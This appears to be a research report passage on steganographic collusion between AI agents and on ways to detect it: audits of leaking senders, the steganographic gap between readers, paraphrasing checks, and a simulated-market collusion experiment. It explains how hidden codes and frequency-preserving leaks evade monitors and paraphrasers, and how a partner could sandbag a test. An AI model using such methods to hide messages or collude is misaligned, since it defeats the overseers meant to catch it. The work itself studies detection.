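The warden must work out whether a source is producing innocent messages or messages with hidden content. He knows the reference distribution and the hiding method, and may choose what the sender hides. He lacks only the key the sender shares with the partner. His advantage is the chance that he says "hidden" when something is hidden, minus the chance that he says it when nothing is. The 14-in-20 rule has an advantage of 79 − 6 = 73 percentage points against the pair in the 75% row. The system is secure if every warden with limited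 computing time and a limited number of questions has only a tiny advantage.

This is a weaker demand than zero relative entropy, because the messages may differ from innocent ones as long as finding the difference would take too much computing. But it is more practical for the sender, since Hopper and colleagues note that earlier work on wardens with unlimited computing power required arbitrarily long shared secrets.

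Steganography of this kind is provably possible if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and much of ordinary encryption depends on it. The second is that the sender can draw samples of innocent messages. These messages must be somewhat unpredictable, since a sender who has only one thing to say can't hide anything in it.

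The proofs assume perfect sampling. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may not be able to produce independent samples, and that a real warden would exploit this. A language model comes much closer to the ideal because it writes by drawing words at random from probabilities it has calculated.

Simmons's prisoners had to agree on a key before their arrest. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026), in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, prove that two AI agents could hold a conversation that no reader with limited computing power could detect, even without agreeing on a key beforehand. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard and that enough of the agents' messages are at least somewhat unpredictable.

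### The missing sample of innocent text

Both definitions assume the overseer knows the reference distribution. In practice he has to estimate it, and a small error can produce many false alarms. Suppose he believes innocent sellers begin half their remarks with S, but the true figure is 60% because supply is steady most of the time. The 14-in-20 rule then flags a quarter of innocent sellers.

He can't simply correct the figure by recording what sellers in the market write, because some of them may be using the code. Anwar and colleagues point out this circularity, and add that normal reasoning varies so much between language models and training methods that a sample from one model may not fit another. A sample can also go out of date. Agents in the virtual towns coined new expressions within days, so an overseer comparing their messages with last week's would have found many anomalies, most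 of them probably slang.

When researchers have no reference distribution, they often ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious or hard to read. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content can look entirely normal and that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a passage of oddly worded reasoning by OpenAI's model o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording was benign or an attempt to encode something.

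An overseer who controls the software can also run an approved copy of the agent on approved instructions and record what it writes. These records would provide a reference distribution for what the agent is authorised to say, although the approved copy may itself reveal more than it should.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) assumes an overseer who knows exactly how often the authorised sender would use each message and how often the agent he is watching does. He also knows which attacks to suspect, but he can't see which private record lay behind any particular message.

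### Two senders with identical messages

Pandey and colleagues consider an assistant that runs on a person's own device, can read their private emails and health records, and hands routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. If an attacker has tampered with the assistant, or if the two agents are colluding, its messages could reveal whether a record contains a particular diagnosis. That answer is only one bit of information, but Schroeder de Witt's warning about single bits applies to this kind of fact.

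Their simplest model is about routing incidents. An agent reads a record and tells its partner which of 16 routes the incident should take. The record also contains a private bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the partner doesn't need. Each message consists of the correct route followed by a digit, 0 or 1. The authorised sender chooses the digit by tossing a coin, while the leaking sender copies the private bit. On average, 100 incidents on the same route would produce these messages:

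| | Coin sender: digit 0 | Coin sender: digit 1 | Copying sender: digit 0 | Copying sender: digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bit is 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Private bit is 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The overseer sees only the totals, which are the same for both senders. Collecting more messages would only give him more precise estimates of two identical distributions. Telling him the correct route for each incident wouldn't help either, because both senders always report it.

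Watching the partner's responses adds nothing here either. In the model, the partner's response depends only on the message, so senders with the same message frequencies produce the same response frequencies. The partner can still treat individual people very differently depending on the sender. Suppose the partner puts a customer on a watch list whenever the digit is 1. Half of all customers end up on the list with either sender. With the coin sender, a customer's private bit doesn't affect whether they are listed, but with the copying sender, the list contains exactly the customers whose private bit is 1.

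The coin sender reveals four bits, because there are 16 equally likely routes and 16 is 2⁴. The copying sender reveals five. A sender can also reveal any amount in between. For example, one that gets the private bit right 89% of the time reveals half a bit more than the coin sender, and its digits are still split evenly. So after a perfect audit, the overseer knows only that the agent is revealing between four and five bits.

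### When an audit settles the question

The frequencies can narrow this range. Suppose the authorised sender used the digit 1 two-thirds of the time and the private bit was still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A leaking sender that kept to those frequencies could not always match the digit to the bit, so the partner would read the bit correctly in at most five messages out of six. A single message could reveal at most 0.459 bits about it. The partner can recover the bit perfectly on every route only if the messages that stand for 1 are exactly as common among authorised messages as a private bit of 1 is among the records.

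The limit loosens when the overseer audits more than one message. Over two such rounds, a sender that knows both private bits in advance can reveal up to 1.394 bits, about three times as much as in one round. Adding up the limits for single messages therefore underestimates how much a conversation could leak.

Pandey and colleagues also work out exactly when the range shrinks to a single value. An agent whose messages match the authorised distribution on every route can leak only one possible amount if, for each route, at least one of the following holds:

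- the route already determines everything else in the private record;
- the route determines the authorised message.

The overseer can tell how much an agent is leaking only if, on every route, either the message has nothing further to reveal or the sender has no choice about what to write. Agents that write in ordinary prose will rarely meet the second condition, since they can describe the same incident in many ways, but a fixed message format can meet it.

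A fact that stays the same across messages is harder to hide. If a customer's diagnosis determined the digit every time, all of that customer's messages would end in the same digit. A fair coin would give ten identical digits only about once in 500 tries, so an overseer who knew where to look would soon notice. However, Pandey and colleagues find that under some conditions even a lasting fact can leak without changing the distribution of the whole transcript.

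### The incident-routing experiment

A digit added to the end of a message is an obvious place to hide something, so Pandey and colleagues ran an experiment with ordinary text written by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They invented 64 incident records, four for each of the 16 routes. Each record listed a fault and its severity, which determined the route, and some administrative details, such as the office that took the report. The private bit came from the administrative details. The model had to state the fault and severity and add a one-sentence summary, and was told not to mention or hint at the administrative details. A simple program then read the fault and severity and picked the route.

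The researchers compared the honest sender with two leaking senders. The first made the private bit readable from the text but could change how often each message appeared. The second was designed to keep the message frequencies unchanged.

| | Honest sender | Leaking sender | Leaking sender that preserves frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bit recovered | 49.90% | 100% | 97.72% |
| Incidents routed correctly | 98.90% | 98.60% | 98.95% |

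The partner could recover the private bit from the first leaking sender in all 8,192 test rounds. An overseer who judged the agents by routing accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a leak. Accuracy dropped slightly, but a second run of the honest sender scored 98.69%, and chance could account for the difference.

Pandey and colleagues then tried several monitors on the messages. The table gives the AUC for telling each leaking sender from the honest one.

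| Monitor | Leaking sender | Leaking sender that preserves frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and length, one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters, one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text is, one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Informed monitor, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Informed monitor, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Monitor told the private bit and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

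The three generic monitors did no better than guessing. The one based on character patterns flagged a slightly higher share of honest messages (6.35%) than of leaking ones (6.23%). The informed monitor did detect a trace of the first leaking sender. It was built with knowledge of how the leak worked, and it calculated how likely the model was to write each text for each of the 64 records. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than a real monitor would have.

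Despite its AUC of 0.972, the informed monitor missed almost half of the leaks at the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance. It caught 36 of 64 leaking sets of 16 messages and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest sets. A single false alarm is too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur in regular use.

### Why discretion helps the leaker

The informed monitor succeeded partly because the honest model disclosed administrative details that its instructions forbade it to state. At least one such detail appeared in 18.8% of its messages. Pandey and colleagues estimate that its messages carried up to 0.26 bits of information about the private bit, compared with 0.74 when the instructions asked for the details.

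The leaking sender favours some messages when the private bit is 0 and others when it is 1. These two distortions cancel out in the overall message frequencies when honest messages don't depend on the bit, but they don't quite cancel when honest messages do. Pandey and colleagues prove that, for this kind of leak and a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the change in the frequencies is proportional to how strongly honest messages depend on the bit. They calculated from the honest messages alone that no monitor reading one message at a time could have an AUC above 0.671. The informed monitor's AUC was 0.645, close to that limit.

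A developer who trains an agent to be more discreet therefore also makes this leak harder to detect, so an overseer can't expect better-behaved agents to make monitoring easier. Discretion is still worth training, because careless agents reveal private details whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

Against the sender that preserved the frequencies, the informed monitor's AUC fell to 0.540 over 16 messages. With only 64 sets of messages from each sender, chance could easily produce a result that far from 0.5. This sender still revealed the private bit 97.72% of the time. The theory predicted that a sender matching the honest messages' frequencies could do so about 98.0% of the time, because those messages were not perfectly balanced on every route. To reach 100%, the sender would have had to shift the frequencies on each route by about two percentage points on average.

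The experiment used one small model and one invented task, and it can't show how often real agents leak anything. The researchers caused the leak by controlling the software that ran the model, as an attacker might, so the model did not choose to reveal the bit. They added the frequency-preserving sender after the main study, reusing messages the model had already written. Such a sender must know a good deal about what authorised messages look like, and a real attacker might not. These limits matter less for the result about the coin and the copied bit, which is proved mathematically and holds even for an overseer with unlimited data.

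### What the private records would add

An overseer who can match messages to records would quickly tell the coin sender from the copying sender. If a digit ever differs from the private bit, the agent must be the coin sender. If the overseer initially thinks the two equally likely, one digit that agrees makes the copying sender twice as likely as the coin sender. Checking one message against its record would let the overseer identify the sender correctly three times out of four. Over ten messages, the coin sender would match all ten private bits only about once in 1,000 tries.

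The same thing happened in the experiment. The monitor given the true private bit and the code perfectly separated both leaking senders from the honest one over sets of 16 messages. It flagged all 512 sets from the first leaking sender and about 3% of the honest sets.

Knowing the code made this much easier. The FBI had a similar advantage once it suspected that Dickinson's dolls were ships. In theory, an overseer who knows exactly how often each message occurs with each record doesn't need the code to calculate how much the messages reveal. But records contain many facts and texts have many features, so finding an unknown link between them could take far more than 16 messages.

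The records are also the information the overseer was supposed to protect. A hospital that wants to be sure its assistant isn't leaking diagnoses would have to show those diagnoses to the auditor. The auditor would also need to know which record the agent was reading when it wrote each message. Ordinary network logs don't include this, and a compromised agent can't be trusted to report it, so someone would have to build trustworthy logging of it into the system beforehand.

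Even correctly matching every record to its message may not be enough if the sender and partner share a secret key. Pandey and colleagues prove that with a fresh random key for each message and an evenly balanced bit, the messages can be related to the records exactly as an honest sender's would be. An overseer would then find nothing wrong, while the partner could use the key to recover the private bit almost every time. The proof assumes that the partner's visible response depends only on the message. If the partner acts on what it has decoded, its actions will start to correlate with the private records, and an overseer who has both could notice.

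## Comparing what a message is worth to different readers

An overseer who finds nothing in the messages and private records can still compare how much different readers gain from a message. Hidden content is there for the partner to use, so Anwar and colleagues reason that a message probably contains something only the partner can read if an equally able outsider gains less from it.

This comparison can distinguish the coin sender from the copying sender, which no count of their messages could do. Suppose the partner and an outsider who doesn't know the code both try to guess each customer's private bit. Both are right half the time with the coin sender. With the copying sender, the partner is always right, while the outsider is still right only half the time. The overseer can notice this difference without a sample of innocent messages, but he needs the true bits to score the guesses.

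### Measuring what a reader gains

Anwar and colleagues build on an existing idea called usable information, which depends on the reader as well as the text. A letter in French may be full of information, but it has no usable information for someone who reads only English. They measure it by success at a task that the overseer chooses:

- Usable information = the reader's best success rate with the message − the best success rate without it
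- Steganographic gap = the partner's usable information − the outsider's
- Normalised gap = the steganographic gap ÷ the partner's usable information

In one experiment, the task was to answer school maths problems, and the message was a model's written reasoning about each problem. Both readers were copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The partner saw the reasoning as written, while the outsider saw a version in which each word had a 50% chance of being encoded with a simple letter-substitution cipher.

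| | Correct without the reasoning | Correct with it | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 32.1% | 90.9% | 58.8 points |
| Outsider | 32.4% | 67.3% | 34.9 points |

The gap is 58.8 − 34.9 = 23.9 points. Dividing by 58.8 gives a normalised gap of 0.41, so the outsider missed about two-fifths of what the partner gained.

The researchers repeated this with different shares of the words in cipher. They also used harder exam questions and puzzles about tracking a coin through a series of flips. These were the normalised gaps:

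| Share of words in cipher | School maths | Exam questions | Coin puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rises smoothly from about 0 to 1, as a measure of hidden content should. The values at the two ends are unsurprising because the partner always had the plain text and never had to decode anything. The experiment tests the measure and doesn't show that a model can hide its reasoning.

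When every word was in cipher, the outsider solved 27.6% of the maths problems, fewer than when it was given no reasoning. Anwar and colleagues count this drop as a gain of zero, because a sensible reader can always ignore a message.

### How this differs from looking for odd messages

The older definition of undetectability is a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a remark is coded, half of all remarks are coded, and the partner always knows the answer. If innocent sellers begin 50% of their remarks with S and colluding sellers 75%, an outsider who sees one remark can be right at most 62.5% of the time. That is 12.5 points better than guessing, while the partner does 50 points better, so the normalised gap is 0.75. If the colluding sellers matched the innocent frequencies perfectly, no statistical test on the messages could tell the two groups apart, and the gap would reach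 its maximum of 1.

The size of the gap also depends less on the amount of hidden information than on its use. One bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it, so this comparison suits an overseer who shares Schroeder de Witt's worry about single bits. An invisible watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text might contain far more information and produce no gap, because knowing the company doesn't help anyone solve the problem.

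### Codewords the outsider doesn't know

Anwar and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model to solve coin puzzles. One reasoned in plain words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each version then served as the partner reading its own reasoning, and one of the three served as the outsider.

| Partner's codewords | Outsider's codewords | Codewords unknown to the outsider | Normalised gap |
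|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | Four | 0.92 |
| Two | None | Two | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | Two | 0.29 |
| Four | Four | None | About 0 |

Two unknown codewords made a much bigger difference to an outsider who knew no codewords. Perhaps understanding "Sun" helps a reader work out "East" from context, and the outsider had no codeword to start from. Either way, an overseer can't estimate the gap by counting unfamiliar words and has to test the outsider. The researchers told the models which codewords to use, so this isn't evidence that models invent such codes themselves.

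Giving the outsider longer to think narrowed the gap. The longer the researchers made two models reason about the two-codeword texts, the more often the models worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant. The instructions made this easier by telling the models to decode any codewords they found. Still, an overseer who finds a gap should give the outsider more time before concluding that a code is unreadable.

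### Choosing the outsider

All of this depends on the outsider being as able as the partner and trying equally hard. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it solved programming problems and planted a backdoor. A backdoor here is a flaw that one secret input would trigger, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. With GPT-5 as the outsider, the normalised gap was 0.65 after 5,000 training examples and 1.00 after 6,000.

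The partner was getting much worse at reading the code, even though that pattern makes the code look steadily better. The share of secrets it recovered fell from 87% after 5,000 examples to 24% after 6,000, so the gap before normalising fell from 56 points to 24. GPT-5 also often returned an empty reply when it received text in cipher, possibly because of its safety training. With an untrained GPT-4.1 as the outsider, which did attempt the task, the normalised gap after 6,000 examples was only 0.20. An overseer may therefore mistake an outsider's refusal to read a message for an inability to read it.

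The gap can be negative when the outsider is weak. The researchers gave maths reasoning that contained no cipher to a smaller model from the same family as the partner. The smaller model's success rate rose from 14.8% to 92.7%, a gain of 77.9 points, while the partner gained 58.8 points. The gap was therefore −19.1 points. The smaller model gained more from a worked solution because it could solve so few problems unaided.

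If the gap starts below zero, it can stay negative even when the text contains a code. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the smaller model still gained slightly more than the partner, so the gap was −2.5 points. An overseer who flagged only positive gaps would have passed the text. With the equally able outsider, the gap was 5.2 points.

Weak outsiders can also cause false alarms. Suppose a message contains an open but unreliable hint about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A competent reader who uses the hint is right 69% of the time, and an outsider who always says yes is right 50% of the time. The normalised gap is 1 even though nobody has hidden anything.

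Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several outsiders of different ability. If the gap persists with the most capable ones, a code becomes a more likely explanation. The code may not be deliberate, because the partner may share more context with the sender, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. Which company made the outsider could also matter, since Tailor and colleagues tested models from three companies and found that they differed a lot in how well they read the same texts.

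### Choosing the task

The same text can show no gap on one task and a large gap on another. The cipher in the maths experiment changed letters but not digits, so Anwar and colleagues had first spelled out the numbers. When they skipped this step and put every word in cipher, the outsider still solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with the partner's 90.6%, apparently because it could find the answer from the numbers alone.

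For the second task, about half the texts had an added sentence in which the model seemed to know it was being tested, and the readers had to say which texts those were. The partner was right 95.2% of the time and the outsider 50.4%. An overseer who checked only the maths would have concluded that there was nothing hidden in the text.

Their loan experiment, adapted from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, is harder to interpret. In the training data, lenders always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. A model learned to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, using a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. It then read its own summary and predicted the lender's decision.

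With the summaries, the trained model (the partner) and the untrained model (the outsider) each predicted 88% of decisions correctly. The summaries raised the outsider's accuracy by about 22 points and the partner's by only 11, which gives a normalised gap of −1. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, the summaries didn't help either model. There was no positive gap on either task because any capable reader could take the tone as a verdict on the applicant, even though it depended on nationality.

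Anwar and colleagues conclude that this was a public code and therefore not steganography. That fits their definition, but the summaries still conveyed a decision based on nationality without stating it. A zero gap means only that the partner has no advantage as a reader. The mine managers' conversation would pass the same test, because an outsider with the listening manager's knowledge would understand every remark just as well. Anwar and colleagues add that in Farquhar's longer training runs, the model eventually moved from tone to a code that the untrained model read less well.

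Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a sender could hide a message that makes no difference to any task on the list. But adding tasks never lets more messages go undetected, so an overseer does best with a varied list based on the harms he most fears.

The test also has to include all the information the partner will have when it acts. Suppose a hidden bit indicates whether the partner should follow or reverse a signal that appears only in real use. A test without that signal would measure a gap of zero, because the bit is useless on its own. For a model, information about whether it is being tested could be such a signal.

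### When an overseer can run the comparison

Anwar and colleagues set three conditions. The overseer must be able to intercept the message and replay it to each reader separately. The overseer must also be able to test their responses safely, for example in a sealed-off copy of the software where a dangerous action does no damage. Finally, the hidden content must affect the partner's behavior before the test ends.

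A model's written reasoning usually meets all three conditions, because the overseer can show it to any other model and grade the answers immediately. The comparison fails if the partner waits until next month to use what it has learned. It may also fail if the partner takes only actions that public news would justify, as a cautious investor with a secret tip would.

A partner that recognises the test could also do badly on purpose. It would have to be careful, because ignoring the message completely would look odd, and to close the gap exactly it would have to match the outsider's performance. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the outsider's identity secret or using several outsiders. They also suggest looking for differences between the two readers' responses without using a task that has known answers, but leave that for future work.

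### Anthropic's paraphrasing check

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) also judges hidden content by its usefulness, but it changes the text, whereas Anwar and colleagues change the reader. Roger took 10,000 correct pieces of maths reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model (the model before its later training) on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If Claude had been relying on a code in the wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two copies scored almost the same.

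Anthropic repeated the check on 11,000 pieces of reasoning for its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again on 9,000 for Claude Mythos Preview. The scores were very similar both times. The company concluded that people can probably understand most of the information these models use in their maths reasoning. To save effort, it ran both checks on reasoning from earlier versions of the models, and it expects any code would have emerged gradually enough to show up there. It also warns that a model with no code may still leave important things out of its reasoning.

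Anwar and colleagues object that either result is ambiguous. If the two copies score the same, there may have been no code, the paraphrases may have preserved one, or the base model may never have learned to read it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphrasing may have destroyed a code or damaged ordinary reasoning. Roger had raised some of these doubts too, including that an unusual style may just be harder to learn.

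To test the objection, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to mark applicants' nationality in loan summaries with six simple codes. Two used formatting, such as numbered or dashed lists, two used wording, and two used meaning. The model predicted the lender's decision from its own summaries. It was always right when the summaries had not been paraphrased, and without a code it could have been right only about 70% of the time. Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers. One followed a version of Roger's instructions adapted for ordinary prose, and the other was instructed to disrupt every possible code.

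| Type of code | Correct on original text | After Roger-style paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The Roger-style paraphrase removed only one of the six codes completely. The aggressive paraphrase disrupted all the formatting and wording codes, but a model that compared samples before and after paraphrasing classified the content of 16% of the summaries as damaged. In one case, the aggressive paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. Neither paraphrase had much effect on the meaning codes.

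The gap between readers was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was overstated because the outsider had trained on short, bulleted summaries and did badly with the long ones that this code happened to produce. When asked to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, the outsider succeeded 65% of the time instead of 48%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to about 35.

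These results show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a code, but not that it failed in Anthropic's 2026 checks. The researchers planted clear codes in loan summaries, whereas a code that emerged during training might be messier and easier to destroy. A maths solution may also leave less room for choosing what to mention. Anthropic also used a newer paraphrasing prompt, which copied fewer long passages than Roger's original. Anthropic's results are decent evidence that the models weren't relying on exact wording to solve maths problems, but they provide little evidence about codes carried by meaning or about other kinds of work.

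Anthropic's method requires retraining a model twice, while an overseer can compare readers with a set of prompts. But the comparison needs a trusted outsider as able as the model under test, and a company checking its strongest model may not have one. Anwar and colleagues also used the gap between readers as a target for training a paraphraser that makes coded reasoning readable.

### From one model to two agents

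Most of these experiments concern a model reading its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say that the method extends easily to two agents if the overseer treats the sender and the partner separately, and the calculation carries over. Suppose the colluding sellers want to hold their asking price half the time and lower it the other half. The partner guesses the instruction correctly 50% of the time without the remark and 100% of the time with it, a gain of 50 points. If the remark's ordinary meaning lets an outsider guess correctly 60% of the time, the outsider gains 10 points, and the normalised gap is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8.

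Getting those numbers is much harder with two agents. To score the guesses, the overseer has to know which instruction the sender meant, and he can't learn that from a passive audit. He could measure the readers' profits instead, but a seller's profit also depends on what everyone else in the market does.

The overseer also has to find the listener the message is meant for. When a model reads its own reasoning, that listener is the model itself, but ten sellers make 90 possible pairs of sender and listener. If he tests the wrong listener, he may find no gap even though two sellers are using the code.

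Dineen and colleagues found that some pairs of agents develop their conventions through repeated interaction, so a fresh copy of the partner might not know the code. The overseer would have to give it the record of earlier conversations. If the outsider gets the same record, it may learn the code too, and the gap between the two readers may disappear. If only the partner gets it, the partner may do better just because it knows more about the market.

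Replaying a message also requires access to the agents. An overseer who has only the logs of a closed market can't replay messages and has to compare how the partner and the other sellers reacted at the time.

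## A secret code in a simulated market

An overseer who has saved the full prompts from a market (everything each agent read before it acted), not only the messages, can put an agent back in the same position and change one message. Denamganaï uses this to test for a private code by rewording a message without changing its meaning, then checking whether the new wording changes how the partner acts but not how an outsider in the same position acts.

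### The market and its five versions

The two colluding sellers from the start of this report come from this experiment, which uses a market that Agrawal, Teo and colleagues built earlier to study when AI sellers fix prices (*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, 2025). The agents trade metal in lots, each worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price is $90. Every hour, each seller can ask a price for one lot and each buyer can bid for one. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. If a buyer bids $94 and the matched seller asks $92, they trade at $93. Each seller can also send the other sellers one message an hour, which they read at the start of the next hour.

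Denamganaï ran a smaller version with three sellers, three buyers and ten hours of trading. All the agents used the same language model, DeepSeek v4-flash. One seller was the sender and another was the partner. There were ten markets in each of five conditions:

| Condition | What the sender and partner had |
|---|---|
| No collusion | No agreement; the sender made neutral remarks |
| Joint reward | A bonus that depended on their combined profit; neutral remarks |
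| Stated intention | The joint reward; the sender also announced its plan openly, as in "Sticking with my ask this hour" |
| Code | The joint reward, and a code in the wording of neutral remarks |
| Code and stated intention | The code, plus an openly announced plan that agreed with it in some hours and contradicted it in others |

A script wrote all the sender's messages. It used the same remarks equally often in the joint reward and code conditions, so an overseer could not tell from the sender's messages alone which of these two markets it was watching.

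### Measuring a reaction to wording

The test builds on research into agents that learn to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what another agent does. In its experiments, agents trained on simple games showed signalling without listening. Their messages revealed their next moves but did not change what the other agent did, so a pattern in someone's messages does not prove that anyone is using it.

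Deleting a message would be a poor test for a code, because any listener might miss the information in it. A paraphrase keeps the information and changes only the wording, which should matter much less to a listener who doesn't know the code. For each hour it examines, the test works as follows:

1. Give the partner's original prompt to a fresh copy of its model five times. Record whether each reply lowers, holds or raises the partner's previous asking price, or withdraws it.
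2. Collect five more replies to the same prompt, to see how much they vary by chance.
3. Have another model paraphrase the sender's message, and collect five replies to the prompt with the paraphrase in it.
4. Measure how far the replies in step 3 differ from those in step 1, and subtract the difference between steps 1 and 2.
5. Repeat all this with an outsider, which is a copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instruction, memory and notes.
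6. Subtract the outsider's score from the partner's.

The difference between two sets of replies is their total variation distance. If a fraction p(a) of the first set and q(a) of the second choose action a, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

This is the share of replies that would have to change category for the two sets to match. It is 0 if they already match and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose the replies for one hour were:

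| Listener and message | Lower | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, original | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Partner, original again | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Partner, paraphrase | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Outsider, original | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outsider, original again | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Outsider, paraphrase | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The paraphrase shifts the partner's replies by ½(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6. The partner's two sets of replies to the original differ by 0.2 by chance, so subtracting that leaves a score of 0.4. The paraphrase shifts the outsider's replies by 0.2, the same amount as chance, so the outsider's score is 0. The gap between the two scores is 0.4.

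Without the subtraction in step 4, a partner that was merely more erratic than the outsider could appear to be reading a code. Chance can also make a single hour's score negative, so Denamganaï averaged the scores over 40 hours for each row of the results.

### What the test found

| Condition | Partner minus outsider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | −0.086 to 0.042 |
| Joint reward | −0.012 | −0.126 to 0.095 |
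| Stated intention | −0.100 | −0.224 to 0.000 |
| Code | 0.590 | 0.411 to 0.748 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.480 | 0.317 to 0.640 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.525 | 0.298 to 0.737 |

The gap is large wherever there was a code and close to zero everywhere else. The openly stated intention is the least clear case, because its interval only just reaches zero. A negative gap would mean that the outsider reacted to the wording more than the partner did, so it would not make an overseer suspect a code.

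The 0.590 gap comes from a second run. In the first, the gap was 0.615, all of it from the partner, since the outsider scored 0.000. But the first outsider hadn't known the partner's previous asking price, which might have explained why the two behaved differently. Denamganaï gave the second outsider that price, and the gap barely changed.

The outsider still tended to ask for more than the partner. In the code condition, 89% of its replies to the original message counted as "raise". That could hide a reaction, because a change from a large increase to a small one would still count as "raise". Denamganaï therefore also compared each listener's replies with its own typical asking price. By this measure, the gap with the code was 0.635, and the intervals for the three conditions without a code all included zero.

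The outsider might also have scored zero because it ignored the sender. To check this, Denamganaï compared the outsider's replies to the actual message with its average behaviour over four other messages the sender might have sent. When the sender stated its intention openly, the outsider's behaviour shifted by 0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. This is a small effect, though it was 0.137 when measured against the outsider's own typical price. A seller has good reason to distrust what a competitor announces, so a weak reaction doesn't mean the outsider failed to understand.

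The partner did not always follow the code. In a trial before the main experiment, it followed 35 of 36 coded instructions. When the sender also announced a plan, the partner followed the code in 34 of 46 hours when the plan and the code agreed, but in 25 of 44 when they conflicted, which is not much better than chance. The gap in the conflicting hours was still about 0.53. The test measures any change in behaviour when the wording changes, so it can detect a partner that follows the code unreliably.

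The result also depends on the paraphrases keeping the meaning of the originals. A judge model found that all 80 from the earlier markets did, as did 151 of 160 from the later ones. But the same model had written the paraphrases, and in a check beforehand it recognised only 81% of the pairs with the same meaning. The conditions without a code are better evidence, because paraphrases from the same model produced no positive gap there.

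### What the message monitors found

Denamganaï also asked another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, whether each market contained collusion. Given only the sender's messages, the model answered "no" for all 50 markets, including the 20 where the sender announced its plans openly. This may be because one seller talking about its own price doesn't sound like an agreement.

When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten innocent markets. It flagged all ten markets in each of the joint reward and stated intention conditions, nine with the code and a stated intention, and six with the code alone. With so few markets, chance could explain the lower count for the code alone, but the monitor clearly wasn't detecting the code. It never named the two sellers who were colluding.

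Other work has also found that messages and actions can give different impressions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel without telling them to collude. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained an advantage over their teammates compared with runs without the channel. A judge reading the messages became clearly more suspicious of only two models. This comparison may overstate how much collusion the judge missed, because any gain above zero counted as an advantage, and about half the models could have shown one by chance.

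### Codes the test cannot see

The test cannot detect meaning codes. If a perfect paraphrase keeps the meaning of a message, and both listeners' actions depend only on that meaning, then each listener behaves the same way before and after the paraphrase. Both distances are therefore zero, and so is the gap between them, however much the partner knows that the outsider doesn't.

Velvalee Dickinson's doll letters would have escaped the test in this way, because rewording them would have made no difference to readers, whether or not they knew her code.

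An overseer could replace the message with one that has a different meaning and see whether the partner reacts more strongly than the outsider. But the partner might do so for innocent reasons, such as trusting the sender more because of past honest dealings. Paraphrasing the message instead avoids that problem, because a listener who trusts the sender has no obvious reason to react differently to two wordings with the same meaning.

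### Three forms of collusion

Denamganaï divides collusion into three forms according to where an overseer could find evidence of it. In the first, agents openly agree on a price, so the evidence is in their words. In the second, they communicate through a private channel, so their words look innocent and the evidence is in how the partner reacts. In the third, incentives alone lead agents to keep prices high, and they don't need to tell each other anything.

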